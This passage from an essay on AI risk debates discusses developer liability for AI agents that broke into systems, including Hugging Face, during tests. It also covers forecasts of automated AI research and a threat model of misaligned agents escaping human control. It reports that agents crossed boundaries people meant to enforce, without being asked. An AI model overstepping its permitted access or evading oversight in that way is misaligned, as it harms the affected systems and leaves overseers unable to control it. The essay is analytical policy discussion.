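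Blaming the company still makes legal sense, since a court can't fine a model. Agencia SINC says the three researchers wanted such break-ins called "cybercrimes" and developers held directly liable. The word "crime" is awkward if it suggests that the model had criminal intent, the kind of anthropomorphism López de Mántaras objects to. Negligence by the developer is a simpler basis for liability. In November, California sued OpenAI, arguing that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

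OpenAI might argue, much as Oliver does, that nobody could have predicted this behaviour. But a company can know that a system is unpredictable without knowing what it will do or when, and that is a reason to isolate it properly.

The break-ins also expose a gap in Barro's advice to regulate uses. They happened in the developers' own tests, so a law that applied only once customers used a product would come too late. In the law article, Barro broadly approves of the AI Act's exemption for scientific research because he thinks the limits should be on uses. The Act goes beyond uses by also putting duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but SMC Spain notes that the Act doesn't explicitly mention agents.

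His comparison with cars points towards stricter rules than his article does. Governments regulate driving, but they also require brakes and crash tests before a manufacturer can sell a car. The AI equivalent would be rules for the model and for how companies test it. In the remarks SMC Spain quotes, Barro asks for safeguards around the technology but doesn't say whether he would support such rules.

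### The case for expecting worse

Mayo (2026), in the EFE news agency report *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"*, says the extinction debate is about agents, not the chatbots people are used to. However, the same language model can run both.

The worry depends on four things all happening. AI would have to become good enough at AI research to speed up its own development. The resulting systems would have to act faster or more skilfully than people can supervise, and their behaviour would have to conflict with what people want, which researchers call misalignment. People would also have to fail to stop them in time.

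Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the most direct argument about speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while political institutions move far more slowly. He had warned in January 2026 that superhuman AI could cause civilization-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. If he is right about the speeds, his call in September to "pace the frontier" follows fairly naturally, because slowing AI down is one of the few ways to give institutions more time.

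The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, expects AI progress to speed up sharply. In its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, its forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

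Much depends on that estimate, and other researchers expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Epoch AI's test, in which models failed to match a recent human training method, suggests that good research ideas are harder to automate than code. Still, a 20% chance within about two years is high for someone arguing the sceptical side.

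Capable AI would not necessarily lead to extinction. But Vázquez reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next decade at over 10%. Vázquez suspects some exaggeration or a search for headlines. Hubinger's figure is a judgment, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10% and spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 1% a year. One could reasonably say that such a danger isn't imminent, but no aviation authority would let an aircraft fly with it. So even if both men were right, Barro's denial that we are on the brink wouldn't justify ignoring Hubinger. Their real disagreement is over whether the estimate has any basis.

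The incidents of 2026 give the warnings of extinction some basis. In them, skilled AI agents crossed boundaries that people had intended to enforce, without anyone asking them to. The incidents don't show a system that people were unable to stop, or one that could keep itself running against worldwide opposition. Barro's "no basis" is well supported if he means that nobody has demonstrated this last ability, but it is too strong if it covers the earlier steps as well.

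### Whether a commercial motive counts against a warning

Spanish experts disagreed about the calls to slow down. Some pointed to economic problems, while others held that the risks were real (Chávarri, 2026, *Inversiones desbocadas y peligro para la humanidad*). Both groups could be right, because a company can have trouble paying for its investments and also be building something dangerous. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay could be read as a threat assessment and as a "positioning statement".

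A warning can be true even if the motive behind it makes it worthless as evidence. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of warning of catastrophe whether or not the danger is real, because warnings attract investors. Its warning then shouldn't change anyone's mind. If the chance of a warning were still 90% when the danger was real but only 30% when it wasn't, the warning should triple the odds that the danger is real. People who distrust Amodei mostly disagree with those who trust him about how likely he would be to give a warning if there were no danger. They can avoid that dispute by looking at evidence that doesn't depend on his word.

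Some of it comes from outside the companies, such as the UN committee's conclusion and METR's investigation. Admitting to a break-in shows customers that the model is powerful, but it is an odd form of advertising because it also invites lawsuits. As for the slowdown, Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Chatbot subscribers then sued four of the companies over an alleged illegal agreement to slow development, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. A slowdown that the leading companies arranged among themselves could protect them from competitors, which is a good reason for governments to set the terms but a much weaker reason to think there is no danger. Amparo Alonso, an AI professor at the University of A Coruña, made a similar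 distinction in El Español's *¿Es realmente peligrosa la inteligencia artificial?* (2026). She noted that this wasn't the first such alarm, but insisted that technology companies must not be left to manage the matter.

The same test applies to sceptics such as Barro, who runs a publicly funded research centre and says the state has neglected investment in academic AI. He would benefit if people believed him, and he may well be right.

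### Between superintelligence and business as usual

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) take a position compatible with much of what Barro says. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but reject both the defence of the status quo and the expectation that superintelligence will remake society. They argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

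They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In Barro's comparison, this would mean working on the roads and the drivers as well as the engine. The advice is useful even to someone who shares Hubinger's fears, because better cybersecurity helps against both criminals and AI agents that escape human control.

Their argument about pace is strongest for hospitals, courts and schools, which have to retrain people and change their rules before they can use AI widely. It is weaker for AI research, which happens inside a few companies that are already eager to automate it. Kapoor and his colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. If it did, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection, and Barro's roads and signs would have to be ready before the faster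 cars arrived.
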